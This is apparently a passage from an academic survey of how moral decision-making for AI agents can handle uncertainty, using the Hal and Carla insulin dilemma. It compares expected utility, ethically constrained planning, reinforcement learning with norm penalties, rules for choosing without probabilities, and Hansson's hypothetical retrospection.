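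Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, raise a different objection, based on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral and other norms have in common. Philosophers generally hold that reasons come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and that an action can be good in one respect and bad in another. Going for a run, for example, is uncomfortable but healthy. A single reward function allows only one respect in which an action can be good, so an agent that maximises it can justify a decision only by reporting that the total was highest. This is a serious loss for legal reasoning, because an opponent needs to know which value to challenge. A programmer could keep a separate score for each value and add them only at the end, which would preserve the reasons but still require weights.

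Combining probabilities, moral priorities and utilities into one number can also hide where that number came from. *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) proposes choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Each term in the calculation multiplies the probability of a circumstance, the priority of a moral principle in that circumstance, and the utility of the action. A 30 per cent chance that a pedestrian is present therefore affects a term in the same way as a 30 per cent priority for pedestrian safety, although the first is a factual matter that can be investigated and the second is a moral judgement.

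Another limit is technical. Makarova and Abbas report that some common goals cannot be expressed as a single reward that an agent collects step by step. They describe a home-care robot that should finish its tasks quickly, but should usually serve breakfast after the shower and give medication after breakfast, except on fasting days. Designing a reward that balances these demands is difficult. This limit concerns rewards for single steps more than expected utility itself, since a utility for the whole day could account for the order of tasks.

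### Who bears the risk?

Expected utility adds up the risks of death without regard to who bears them. If Hal takes the insulin at once, the total risk falls, but Carla goes from no risk to a 25 per cent chance of death. A 50 per cent chance of Hal dying and a 50 per cent chance of Carla dying would both have an expected utility of −5, even though the insulin is Carla's and she has done nothing to cause the problem.

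Kolker and colleagues also consider Hal's and Carla's utilities separately. On the figures above, taking the insulin at once is worth −2.5 to each of them, and waiting throughout is worth −8.4 to Hal and 0 to Carla. Hal is therefore better off if the insulin is taken at once, and Carla is better off with waiting. This conflict isn't visible in the totals, but separating the utilities doesn't resolve it.

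A consequentialist would reply that impartiality is a virtue of the method. Hal's death is as bad as Carla's, and a rule that protected whoever was already safe would favour the lucky. If being harmed by another person is worse than dying of an illness, the modeller can give Carla's death a larger negative value. If Hal's death is valued at −10 and Carla's at −x, taking the insulin at once has an expected value of −2.5 − 0.25x, which is better than waiting throughout as long as x is below 23.6. Hal may therefore take it at once even if her death counts twice as much as his.

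Fairness is harder to include in this way when it concerns the chances themselves. Suppose there is one dose for two patients with equal claims, and whoever misses out will die. Giving it to Hal outright and tossing a coin both lead to one death, so both are worth −10, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. A consequentialist can describe the outcome as "one person dies after a fair draw" and assign it a higher value, but every state must then include how the decision was made.

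### Small chances of disaster

If each death has a utility of −10, an action that is certain to kill one person and an action with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people both have an expected utility of −10. Someone who fears catastrophe more than scattered deaths will think the second is worse. Defenders of maximising expected utility can again reply that the numbers should change. If losing a million people at once is worse than losing them separately, because it destroys a whole society, the disaster should have a utility below −10 million.

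The opposite worry is that tiny probabilities can dominate the decision. If someone tells Hal that taking the insulin has a one-in-a-billion chance of somehow killing ten billion people, this adds −100 to the calculation and outweighs everything else. Learned Hand's negligence formula has the same feature.

Consequentialists can answer that ignoring small risks is worse. If 1,000 people each impose an independent one-in-1,000 risk of killing somebody, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent, even though each person could call their own risk negligible. This argument is convincing for measured risks, such as the side effects of a vaccine, but much less so when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, because the decision then depends almost entirely on a guess.

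### Duties

Kolker and colleagues also consider an absolute duty not to steal. Taking the insulin breaks this duty whether both people live or both die, so no change in the probabilities of death would make it permissible. Only the policy of waiting throughout complies, and it gives Hal a 16 per cent chance of survival.

A consequentialist can give the theft a negative value, −t. Taking the insulin at once is then worth −5 − t, which is better than waiting throughout as long as t is below 3.4. Hal would leave the insulin only if a theft were more than a third as bad as a death. Most people would accept this answer for Hal, but somebody who believes in an absolute duty not to steal would reject the calculation, because for them no finite value of t is large enough.

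Absolute duties are also hard to apply under uncertainty. Suppose Hal finds insulin in a shared fridge and there is a 2 per cent chance that it belongs to Carla. If the duty forbids any risk of theft, he can hardly take anything. If it allows a small risk, somebody must decide how small. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) allows a small risk, treating a moral constraint as fulfilled as long as the agent is sufficiently unlikely to violate it. Duty-based approaches therefore need probabilities too, but they use them to set limits on risk rather than to calculate expected value.

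### Actual and expected results

Consequentialists disagree about whether an action is right because of its actual results or its expected results. If Hal takes the insulin at once, there is a 10 per cent chance that both of them die. If they do, his action was wrong judged by its actual results, because waiting would have killed at most one person. He still made the right decision judged by its expected results, and was unlucky.

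The two standards can serve different purposes. Actual results explain why Hal would regret what he did, but he can't use them to decide because he doesn't know them yet. Expected results can guide his choice and are a fairer basis for blaming him afterwards. Kolker and colleagues' own procedure looks back from each possible outcome, so it brings the later point of view into the decision itself.

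Knoks and Slavkovik draw a related distinction when they criticise "Cake or Death", an early example by Abel and colleagues. An agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them, and it can ask a companion. The right choice earns 1 if baking is ethical and 3 if killing is. If each is equally likely, asking doesn't reduce the reward and a wrong choice earns nothing, then the expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 for asking first, 1.5 for killing at once and 0.5 for baking at once. Abel and colleagues present asking first as the sensible policy. Knoks and Slavkovik object that a policy is moral if it does well by the true moral standard, and that maximising the expected reward only happens to produce such a policy here. An agent that guessed correctly would do just as well by that standard, but nobody could recommend guessing in advance, so expected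 value remains the better guide to action. A bigger flaw in the example is that it gives the highest reward for killing three people.

### Maximising within limits

Several systems keep expected value for the ordinary task and restrict how the agent may pursue it. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, call theirs an ethically compliant autonomous system. It finds the policy with the highest task value among those that satisfy a moral principle:

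maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

Here ρ(π) is true if policy π is moral and false otherwise. Svegliato and colleagues do not add moral penalties to the task reward, because small changes to a reward can have large and unpredictable effects on behaviour, and using a single reward means converting between goods that have no common measure.

They give three examples of a moral principle, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

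- **Divine command theory:** the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state.
- **Prima facie duties:** each neglected duty has a penalty, and the expected total must not exceed a tolerance.
- **Virtue ethics:** in each state the policy must choose an action that a moral exemplar has performed there.

The planner represents a policy by how often, on average, it would perform each action in each state. All three principles are linear in these frequencies, so standard linear programming can find the best permitted policy.

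Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated self-driving car that made three trips across a city. The car's task was to arrive quickly, and it could drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. Pedestrian traffic was light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2. The table shows what they call the "price of morality", the loss in task value compared with an unrestricted car.

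| Moral principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden: speeding, and driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Copy cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Copy cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

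The second and fifth rows are identical because both principles lead the car to drive at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic. The details a developer enters therefore matter more than the ethical theory the principle is named after.

The principle based on duties also relies on expected value. It adds the penalties for different duties into one total, and a certain penalty of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of a penalty of 30 both just meet a tolerance of 3. The objections about common scales and rare disasters apply to this total as much as to a reward. A constrained Markov decision process, as *MoralityGym* (2026) defines it, avoids part of the problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of cost, but each limit still applies to an expected cost.

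In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics had to make the car follow a set of moral requirements in two ways. Defining duties and penalties took them 24 minutes on average, and every resulting policy was optimal and met the requirements. Changing the reward directly took 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies were either too slow or broke the requirements. Although the sample is small, the large difference supports keeping task and morality separate as an engineering method. The study didn't test whether the requirements were good, because the researchers supplied them.

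### Limits on a probability

Makarova and Abbas place the limit on a probability instead of an expected cost. Their agent must satisfy a logical formula such as "with probability at least 0.85, reach the goal without entering the hazard first" and maximise its reward within that limit. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the formula. At each state it discards actions that would make the probability too low and switches to the best remaining action if that increases the reward.

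The method always stays within the limit but may miss the best policy. In a test with a robot on a small grid, the best policy reached the goal safely with probability 0.9 and had a value of 168.42. The basic algorithm stopped at an inferior policy that no single change could improve. Adding random exploration helped, but the algorithm still found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs, depending on the setting.

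Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that a threshold may look arbitrary, but reply that engineers often derive it from component failure rates and a wider safety case. This is a reasonable answer for a robot's motors, but there is no comparable source for deciding how much risk Hal may impose on Carla.

A threshold can also have odd effects. Suppose Carla must have at least an 80 per cent chance of survival. The rule forbids Hal from taking the insulin at once, because that leaves her with a 75 per cent chance. Waiting an hour and then taking it gives her a 90 per cent chance, as calculated at the start, because Hal will probably die before he can take anything. This is the best policy the rule allows, although it raises the expected number of deaths from 0.5 to 0.8. If Hal does survive the hour, he exposes Carla to the same risk that the rule forbade at the start. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm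 would avoid this inconsistency by checking the threshold at every state, but it would leave Hal waiting throughout.

### When no policy is good enough

Sometimes every policy breaks the moral principle. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications and perhaps change the model or the principle. Kolker and colleagues criticise this approach because it may return no policy.

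Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) defend this result in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*. They compare two principles that take account of everyone an action affects. An act-utilitarian principle allows any action whose total expected value for them is within a tolerance of the best. A Golden Rule principle forbids any action that lowers the expected value for any one person by more than the tolerance, so a large benefit to one person can't make up for a large loss to another.

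In their simulation, cars merge from two lanes into one. A car with right of way can let another in or carry on, and each car loses 1 point for every time step it waits. An unrestricted car always carries on.

| Principle | No policy | Always let others in | Depends on the state | Always carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Never | Tolerance below 1.8 | 1.8 to 3.8 | 3.8 or more |
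| Golden Rule | Never | Never | Below 0.48 | 0.48 or more |
| Golden Rule, with an added risk of accidents | Below 0.5 | Never | Never | 0.5 or more |

Act utilitarianism always allows at least one action, because some action always has the highest total. Nashed and colleagues see the Golden Rule's failure to produce a policy as a benefit, since it gives developers a reason to stop and ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. But when accidents are possible, the principle in this test either allows nothing or allows exactly what an unrestricted car would do. Raising the tolerance from just under 0.5 to 0.5 is enough to switch between these two results.

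Stopping to reconsider is good advice for a developer, who can decline to sell the car, but Hal has no such option. Suppose the principle covers both people and compares each person's prospects with the best they could hope for, which is 0 for Carla and −2.5 for Hal. Taking the insulin at once leaves Carla 2.5 below her best prospect. Waiting leaves Hal 4.5 below his, even if he takes the insulin an hour later. With a tolerance of 2, the principle forbids both actions, yet Hal must do one of them. A system meant for people in his position needs a second rule for choosing the least bad violation.

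### Learning from penalties and praise

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error from the rewards it receives. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) represents a moral value as a set of norms and a measure of how praiseworthy each action is. Each norm has a penalty for breaking it. The agent's total reward is the sum of its ordinary reward, its penalties and its rewards for praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethically aligned if it never incurs a penalty and earns as much praise as possible.

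In their example, two agents are each walking down a street to a destination, and rubbish blocks one agent's way. That agent can push it aside quickly, which may hurt the other, or take it to a bin.

| | Other agent is civil | Other agent is uncivil |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for being civil | 5.30 | 4.37 |
| Payoff for being uncivil | 6.38 | 5.45 |

Each agent does better by being uncivil, whatever the other does. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues added a penalty of 10 for throwing rubbish at the other agent and a reward of 10 for putting it in the bin. They repeated the training 300 times in each setting.

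| Setting | Average time per trip | Days on which someone was hurt | Days on which rubbish reached the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral rewards | 3.68 steps | 63% | 13% |
| Penalty only | 4.05 steps | 0% | 45% |
| Penalty and praise | 4.08 steps | 0% | 100% |

The penalty alone stopped the violence, but the agents needed praise to use the bin every time. The civil agents took about 11 per cent longer per trip than those without moral rewards.

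This method adds moral and practical rewards together, which Svegliato and colleagues warn against. However, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues choose numbers large enough that even the worst result of behaving ethically beats the best result of behaving unethically. Many other numbers would also work, so the chosen ones don't measure how bad violence is compared with a delay. If no ethically aligned policy exists, the guarantee no longer applies. The agent will still learn whichever policy has the highest total, but that policy may be the wrong one because the numbers were not chosen to rank violations.

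### Avoiding harm before doing good

Another way to restrict expected value is to rank the goals. *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache et al., 2024) labels each transition by whether it promotes or demotes each of the agent's positive and negative values, much as Atkinson and Bench-Capon do. The agent first finds the policies that cause the least harm, then chooses the one that does the most good from among them.

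To stop an agent from causing harm merely to repair it later, a repair cancels slightly less than the full harm. If h is the harm caused and r the harm repaired, the agent minimises h − r + εr, where ε is between 0 and 1. In their example, which has three policies and no experiments, ε = 0.1 would give these scores:

| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good done | Harm score | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
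| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | First |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.1 | Second |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Third |

For Hal, the result depends on what counts as causing harm. If each person's death is a harm however it comes about, the expected harms are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.84, and he should take the insulin at once. If only what he does to Carla counts, waiting throughout causes no harm and is best, even though he will probably die. The ordering doesn't help to choose between these definitions of harm, and people who disagree about Hal are likely to disagree about which one is right.

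Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have since extended the idea to a full ranking of values. According to Knoks and Slavkovik, the 2026 version gives each value its own reward function. The agent finds the policies that maximise expected reward for the highest value, then narrows these down by the next value, and so on. The agent's own goal counts as one of the values but can never rank first. Knoks and Slavkovik welcome the separate rewards because they allow for different kinds of moral reason. They object that the ranking is the same in every situation, whereas keeping a promise matters less than saving a drowning child but may matter more than giving the same child a minor benefit. They also object that the agent will sometimes put its own success ahead of moral values, because its goal can rank above some of them.

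Uncertainty makes a strict ranking of values harder to defend. If life ranks above freedom, the agent must prefer a policy that lowers somebody's risk of death by one in a billion to every policy that does not, however much freedom it takes away. Since almost any two policies differ slightly in their risk to life, the lower values would rarely affect the decision. Having the agent ignore very small differences in risk would restore their influence, but setting the threshold means deciding how much risk to life a gain in freedom can justify.

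## What can be decided without probabilities?

Expected value and limits on risk both require probabilities, such as the 60 per cent chance that Hal dies within the hour. Someone in Hal's position is unlikely to know them, but may be able to list the possible outcomes. Economists and philosophers have devised several rules for this situation that do not use probabilities. The rules differ over which of the listed outcomes should count. Sinn (1980) attributes the classical ones to Wald, Hurwicz, Niehans and Savage, who published them in the 1940s and 1950s.

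### Ruling out the worse action

The philosopher John Horty starts from dominance, the least controversial idea. One action dominates another if its results are at least as good in every state and better in at least one. A "state" here means a set of circumstances that the agent can't influence, not a stage in a transition system. Horty adapted this ordering from decision theory in *Agency and Obligation* (1996) and later built an ethical theory on it, dominance act utilitarianism, which holds that an action is right unless some alternative dominates it.

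Suppose Hal doesn't know whether he would survive without Carla's insulin, or whether she needs it. Assume for now that it would certainly save him.

| State | Hal takes the insulin | Hal waits |
|---|---|---|
| Hal would survive without it; Carla doesn't need it | Nobody dies | Nobody dies |
| Hal would survive without it; Carla needs it | Carla dies | Nobody dies |
| Hal would die without it; Carla doesn't need it | Nobody dies | Hal dies |
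| Hal would die without it; Carla needs it | Carla dies | Hal dies |

Waiting is better in the second state and taking is better in the third, so neither dominates and both are right, which doesn't help Hal choose between them. The answer would be the same if the second state were a one-in-a-million possibility and the third almost certain, or if going without insulin would only give Carla a headache.

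Horty was mainly interested in what people are obliged to do, and for that purpose it can be an advantage that the rule leaves some actions unranked. In a review of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Bartha (2002) describes Horty's example of a person who may bet $5 on a coin toss, double or nothing. The best outcome is to bet and win, but nobody thinks there is a duty to bet. On Horty's account, a person ought to bring about a result only if every action that fails to guarantee it is dominated by one that does. Betting doesn't dominate refusing, so there is no duty to bet. The account would give the same answer if the person were almost certain to win, because, as Bartha notes, it has no means of representing probabilities.

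Bartha also objects that Horty gives each possible future a single value, the same for everyone. If Hal counts only his own life, taking the insulin dominates, because taking it lets him survive in all four states. If he counts only Carla's life, waiting dominates. The rule gives a definite answer when only one of their lives is counted, but not when both are added into one total.

*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) applies Horty's rule to machines and treats the independent actions of other agents as the states. The states must be independent of the agent's own choice, or the rule can give absurd results. Hal might reason that he will either live through the day or die. If he is going to live, he doesn't need to take the insulin, and if he is going to die, he may as well leave it for Carla. Waiting then dominates, even though whether he lives depends on whether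 he takes the insulin. "Carla buys more insulin" is also unsuitable as a state, because she would buy it in response to Hal taking hers, but "Carla would replace the insulin if Hal took it" is suitable. Bench-Capon points out that even with suitable states, the rule still needs a complete list of outcomes.

### The worst case and the greatest regret

Wald's worst-case rule, also called maximin, is to choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad. In the table above, the worst result of each action is one death, so the two actions tie. The tie breaks if Hal also doubts whether Carla's insulin would be enough to save him.

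The minimax regret rule, from Niehans and Savage, compares actions within each state. An action's regret in a state is the gap between its result and the best result any available action would have had in that state. The agent chooses the action whose greatest regret is smallest.

| State | Deaths if Hal takes it | Deaths if Hal waits | Regret of taking | Regret of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
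| Neither needs the insulin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Carla needs it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Hal needs it, and it is enough | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both need it, and it is enough for Hal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Hal needs it, and it is not enough | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both need it, and it is not enough for Hal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Highest figure** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

Under the worst-case rule, Hal should now wait, because taking the insulin could end in two deaths and waiting in at most one. Maximising expected utility favoured taking it at once. The regret rule still gives a tie, since even in the last state taking the insulin leads to only one more death than waiting. Hurwicz's rule weighs the best and worst results in a proportion the agent chooses. Either action could end with no deaths, so the rule favours waiting if the worst result gets any weight.

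The central objection to the worst-case rule is that it depends only on the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are (Puppe and Schlag, 2006). Suppose Hal adds a state in which a gas leak kills the whole street whatever he does. Both actions now have the same worst result, so waiting no longer ranks higher under the rule, although the gas leak has nothing to do with his choice. Puppe and Schlag show that when some states are always worse than all the others, a person can ignore them without breaking the axioms usually given for the rule. Hal can therefore ignore the gas leak, but not the state in which both people need the insulin and there isn't enough, because waiting there leads to one death, as it does in several other states.

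The gas leak makes no difference to the regret rule, because Hal could have done nothing about it. But in *Evaluating Choice Under Ignorance*, lecture notes for a course on rational choice, Gray finds that this is the only one of eight rules whose ranking of two options can change when other options are added or removed. Suppose Hal could set off for a hospital instead. If he gets there in time, nobody dies. If he doesn't, the result is the same as waiting. The greatest regret for taking the insulin is then 2, because it might lead to two deaths when going to the hospital would have led to none. The greatest regret for waiting is still 1, so waiting now ranks above taking the insulin, although the two were tied before the hospital was an option.

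A supporter of the regret rule can reply that it is sensible to regret a missed chance to save everybody. That seems fair, but the rule has another weakness in this example. Setting off for the hospital is never worse than waiting and sometimes better, yet the two tie because both have a greatest regret of 1. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore rule out dominated actions first.

Hal could also toss a coin, which lowers the greatest regret in the table from 1 to 0.5 if he counts expected deaths. Kolker and colleagues leave randomised policies out of their planner, partly because they think chance arguably has no place in an ethical decision.

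### Different descriptions of the same facts

Another old suggestion is to treat every state as equally likely and maximise expected utility. In the first table, each action leads to two deaths across four states, an average of 0.5. In the second, taking leads to five deaths across six states and waiting leads to four, so Hal should wait.

Suppose that, in the first table, Carla might not need her insulin, either because she has a spare supply or because she is staying in a hospital that provides it. If Hal lists these as separate states, he again has six states, but taking the insulin leads to two deaths across them and waiting leads to three.

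| How Hal describes the states | Worst case | Greatest regret | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Adding whether the insulin is enough | Wait | Tie | Wait |
| Four states, with two reasons why Carla might not need hers | Tie | Tie | Take |

The last row is a serious problem for equal chances, since it only lists one possibility under two names and Hal has learned nothing else about Carla. This doesn't affect the worst-case and regret rules, because repeating a row leaves the highest figure in each column the same. A new distinction affects their results only if it changes what might happen. Even so, a modeller who never asks whether the insulin is enough will get a different answer from one who does.

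### Avoiding blame

An agent that is unsure what other people will do can also consider what it might be to blame for. *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) studies agents that know the outcome of each combination of actions but not what the others will choose. The agents rank their values in levels. To compare two outcomes, they count the values satisfied at the top level and go down a level only if there is a tie. Optimistic agents compare plans by their best outcomes, and pessimistic agents by their worst.

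Judging plans by their worst possible outcome (pessimism) or their best (optimism) can fail to separate a good plan from a bad one. In one example, a childcare robot has toys to share between Adam and Beth. Each child should get a toy, nobody should take a toy from anyone else, and both children should end up with the same number. A pessimistic robot has to allow for Adam blocking everything it does while Beth moves the toys in the worst possible way, so every plan has the same worst outcome, including plans in which the robot snatches toys. An optimistic robot would reject snatching, but optimism fails when several agents could empty a bin, because the best outcome of doing nothing is that somebody else empties it, which is as good as emptying it oneself.

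Grandi and colleagues therefore define two kinds of blame. An agent is actively to blame if its plan guarantees that a value is violated, whatever the others do, and the violation was avoidable. It is passively to blame if a value is violated and the agent could have prevented this, given what the others did. An agent that leaves the bin risks passive blame, which it could avoid by emptying the bin. A robot that doesn't snatch toys avoids blame for snatching even if Adam snatches one.

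They do not turn these definitions into a rule for choosing plans. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024) do so in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, and their results match the earlier rules. They prove that a plan minimises the worst passive responsibility an agent might bear exactly when it minimises the agent's greatest regret. They then allow excuses. An agent criticised for not following another plan has an excuse if other agents might have acted in a way that made its own plan the better one. A plan minimises inexcusable responsibility exactly when no other plan dominates it.

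We can apply this to Hal by treating luck as another agent, as in the earlier models. If he takes the insulin and only Carla needed it, he could have prevented her death, but he has the excuse that he might have been the only one who needed it. If he waits and dies, he could have prevented his own death, but he has the excuse that Carla might have been the only one who needed it. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, show that agents, like Hal, often can't avoid the risk of passive responsibility, because few strategies do best against every response. They can always avoid inexcusable passive responsibility, however.

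This sets a low standard for excuses, since even a remote possibility is enough. Parker and colleagues considered a stricter standard, which requires that the agent's plan could have been better by at least as much as it turned out worse. They did not build on it because it can produce circular preferences, in which one plan is better than a second, the second is better than a third, and the third is better than the first.

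*Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection* (Parker, 2023) compared the rules in a simulation. Two agents each chose one of four actions, and the program randomly set which of four values each pair of actions would satisfy. The table gives average scores over 100,000 rounds.

| Agent's rule | Optimistic partner, same priorities | Optimistic partner, conflicting priorities | Random partner, same priorities |
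|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33.2 | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Pessimistic | 21.4 | 16.4 | 12.3 |
| Least regret | 29.4 | 20.1 | 13.7 |

Optimism works well with an optimistic partner who wants the same things, because both aim for the same outcome. The regret rule does better with a partner who is unpredictable or has other priorities. Parker describes the experiment as preliminary. Comparing average scores also puts the pessimistic agent at a disadvantage, because its rule is meant to avoid the worst rounds, not to raise the average.

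### A range of probabilities

Hal probably knows something about the chances. A doctor might tell him that losing the insulin would give Carla between a 10 and a 40 per cent chance of dying. Hal can represent this as the set of all probabilities in that range and work out the expected result for each.

Let c be the probability that Carla dies if Hal takes the insulin at once, and keep the other figures from the expected utility calculation. Hal's own risk is then 25 per cent if he takes it and 84 per cent if he waits throughout. Taking leads to 0.25 + c expected deaths and waiting to 0.84, so the choice reverses at c = 0.59. (Waiting an hour and then taking the insulin is never the best policy, whatever c is.)

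With the doctor's range, taking leads to between 0.35 and 0.65 expected deaths. It is better than waiting at every point, so Hal doesn't need a more exact figure. If the doctor can only say that Carla's risk is between 10 and 80 per cent, the range for taking is 0.35 to 1.05, and Hal needs a further rule:

- If he may choose any action that is best for some probability in the set, both are permissible.
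- If he compares the worst expected results, he should wait, because 0.84 is lower than 1.05.
- If he compares the greatest regrets, he should take it. Taking could be worse than waiting by 0.21 deaths, and waiting could be worse than taking by 0.49.

The rules disagree again, but only because the range includes 59 per cent. More than one figure can be uncertain: if Hal's hourly risk from waiting is between 30 and 60 per cent, his total risk over two hours is between 51 and 84 per cent, and the turning point for c is between 26 and 59 per cent. Taking is then better if Carla's risk is below 26 per cent, and waiting is better if it is above 59. In between, the answer depends on figures that Hal doesn't have.

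A doctor who can't give a single probability may not be able to give exact limits either, but only has to be careful about limits near the turning point. Whether the upper limit for Carla's risk is 40 or 50 per cent makes no difference to the original calculation.

### Is caution a duty?

Someone who follows the worst-case rule can guarantee, without estimating any probabilities, that no more than one person will die. That matters a lot when the estimates are poor and the harm is permanent. Bench-Capon counts prudence, which he describes as aversion to risk, as a virtue and excessive risk-taking as a vice. But he also mentions Achilles, who chose glory and an early death over a long, obscure life without anyone thinking worse of him. So caution about one's own life may be a matter of taste. A duty of caution towards other people is easier to defend because they, like Carla, haven't agreed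 to the risk.

A duty of caution doesn't settle what Hal should do. He should wait if he considers the worst case for Carla, but take the insulin if he considers the worst case for himself. Waiting looks like the careful choice mainly because it involves doing nothing. The same difficulty arises in Bartha's example of whether to ban research that might lead to cheap energy or to a nuclear disaster. A ban seems cautious only if we ignore the possibility that, without the research, an energy shortage will also cause a disaster.

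Wolfgang Schwarz (2023) goes further and calls all rules for choosing without probabilities terrible, including the worst-case rule. He thinks any minimally rational person can always assign probabilities to the states, as long as these express the person's own confidence and not a known frequency. Hal could come up with a number, but he would have trouble justifying it to Carla or to a court if he had made it up on the spot, and a range is more honest. *Risk, Ignorance, and What We Ought to Do* may be right that neither expected utility, nor the worst-case rule, nor a timid temperament helps anyone discover what they ought to do in a one-off decision of this kind, but Hal still has to choose.

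A duty to find out more is easier to defend than a duty to prepare for the worst, and the tables show that Hal should find out whether Carla needs her insulin. The answer would determine what he should do in both tables, because taking the insulin dominates waiting if she doesn't need it and waiting dominates if she does. Learning that he will die without the insulin would be enough only in the first table, where taking it would then dominate waiting. In the second, Carla's insulin might not save him, so taking it could still turn out better or worse than waiting.

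## Can an action be judged by looking back from each possible outcome?

Under the regret rule, Hal's choice can look bad because of facts he couldn't have known when he made it. To avoid this, the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, asks people to imagine each possible outcome and consider, from that point, whether their decision was right given what they knew when they made it. Computer scientists at the University of Manchester later turned this idea into a procedure for comparing arguments and tested it on Hal and Carla.

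### Defending a decision afterwards

Hansson starts from the everyday warning not to drink too much tonight because you will regret it tomorrow. When an action's results are uncertain, there are several possible tomorrows to consider. Hansson uses the term "branch" for each course that events may take after a decision. His basic rule is to choose an action that is morally acceptable when the person looks back on it from every branch. Several actions may meet this rule, because an action only has to be acceptable, not the best.

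He thinks that maximising expected utility fails this test. After a serious accident, the company responsible seldom calls the accident an acceptable part of a plan that maximised total utility. It either admits that it should have done more or blames somebody else. Official investigators ask how to avoid a similar accident, not whether a calculation justified this one. These responses are good evidence about how people argue but weaker evidence about what is right, because even a blameless company has legal and commercial reasons not to call the harm to victims acceptable.

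Looking back in Hansson's sense means asking, in each branch, what the person should have done given what they knew when they decided. They apply the values they hold now, not values they may acquire later, and they consider the whole course of events, not only how it ended. This differs from predicting regret, because someone who turns down a risky investment may regret it when the company booms and may still have made the right decision.

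Someone defending an action in hindsight may also point to the other possible outcomes. In Hansson's example, a factory owner installs an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If there is never a fire, the owner can still defend the alarm because there might have been one. If there is a fire, the owner may wish they had bought sprinklers, but can reply that a fire was unlikely and that sprinklers would have made other investments impossible. If Hal takes the insulin and Carla dies, he can point out how likely he was to die without it.

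Nobody can examine every branch, so Hansson suggests finding, for each action, the branch where that action would be hardest to defend. The decision-maker should also look back from a time when they would know the same things in every branch. For example, someone choosing between 10,000 euros next month and a lottery ticket with an even chance of 30,000 euros in a year should look back after a year, when the draw has taken place.

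Sometimes no action is acceptable in every branch. Let f(a, v) be the degree to which action a violates moral requirements from viewpoint v, where 0 means not at all. In such cases, Hansson recommends the action whose highest f(a, v) is lowest. This resembles Wald's worst-case rule, but f already depends on what the person knew about probabilities, so an unlikely disaster can be easier to defend than a likely one.

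### Putting other people at risk

Hansson's procedure lets people give probabilities as reasons, but doesn't require them to weigh outcomes by probability in every decision. Suppose a country expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Anyone who looks back on a decision against compulsion has to explain about 100 extra deaths a year. Expected numbers are a strong reason here because chance effects even out over many accidents, but Hansson doesn't extend this argument to rare or unique decisions like Hal's. He also thinks people have more freedom when the figures are doubtful. A doctor who knows that one drug cures 80 per cent of patients and another cures 70 per cent should normally prescribe the first, but has more choice if both figures are unreliable.

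Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, although good enough reasons can override it. Without exceptions, this right would rule out driving, since every driver puts pedestrians at risk. He proposes that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. For example, drivers endanger one another, but they all benefit from being able to drive.

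This may give Hal a better defence than adding up the deaths. Suppose a community allows people with diabetes to take each other's insulin in an emergency, and that Carla is as likely to be the one who needs it as the one who loses it. On the earlier figures, each would then face a 25 per cent risk of death, compared with an average of 42 per cent (half of 84) if whoever lacked insulin always waited. Carla would therefore gain by agreeing to the permission beforehand. The defence is much weaker if she is so careful with her own insulin that she would never need anyone else's.

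An obvious objection is that looking back from an imagined future adds nothing if people keep their present knowledge and values. Hansson replies that imagining that an accident has happened makes people think about it more seriously and concretely. He suggests that risk managers should make decisions that they could defend even after an accident. That is plausible advice for people, but it isn't a reason to build the procedure into a computer, since vivid examples don't have this effect on a program.

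### Turning branches into arguments

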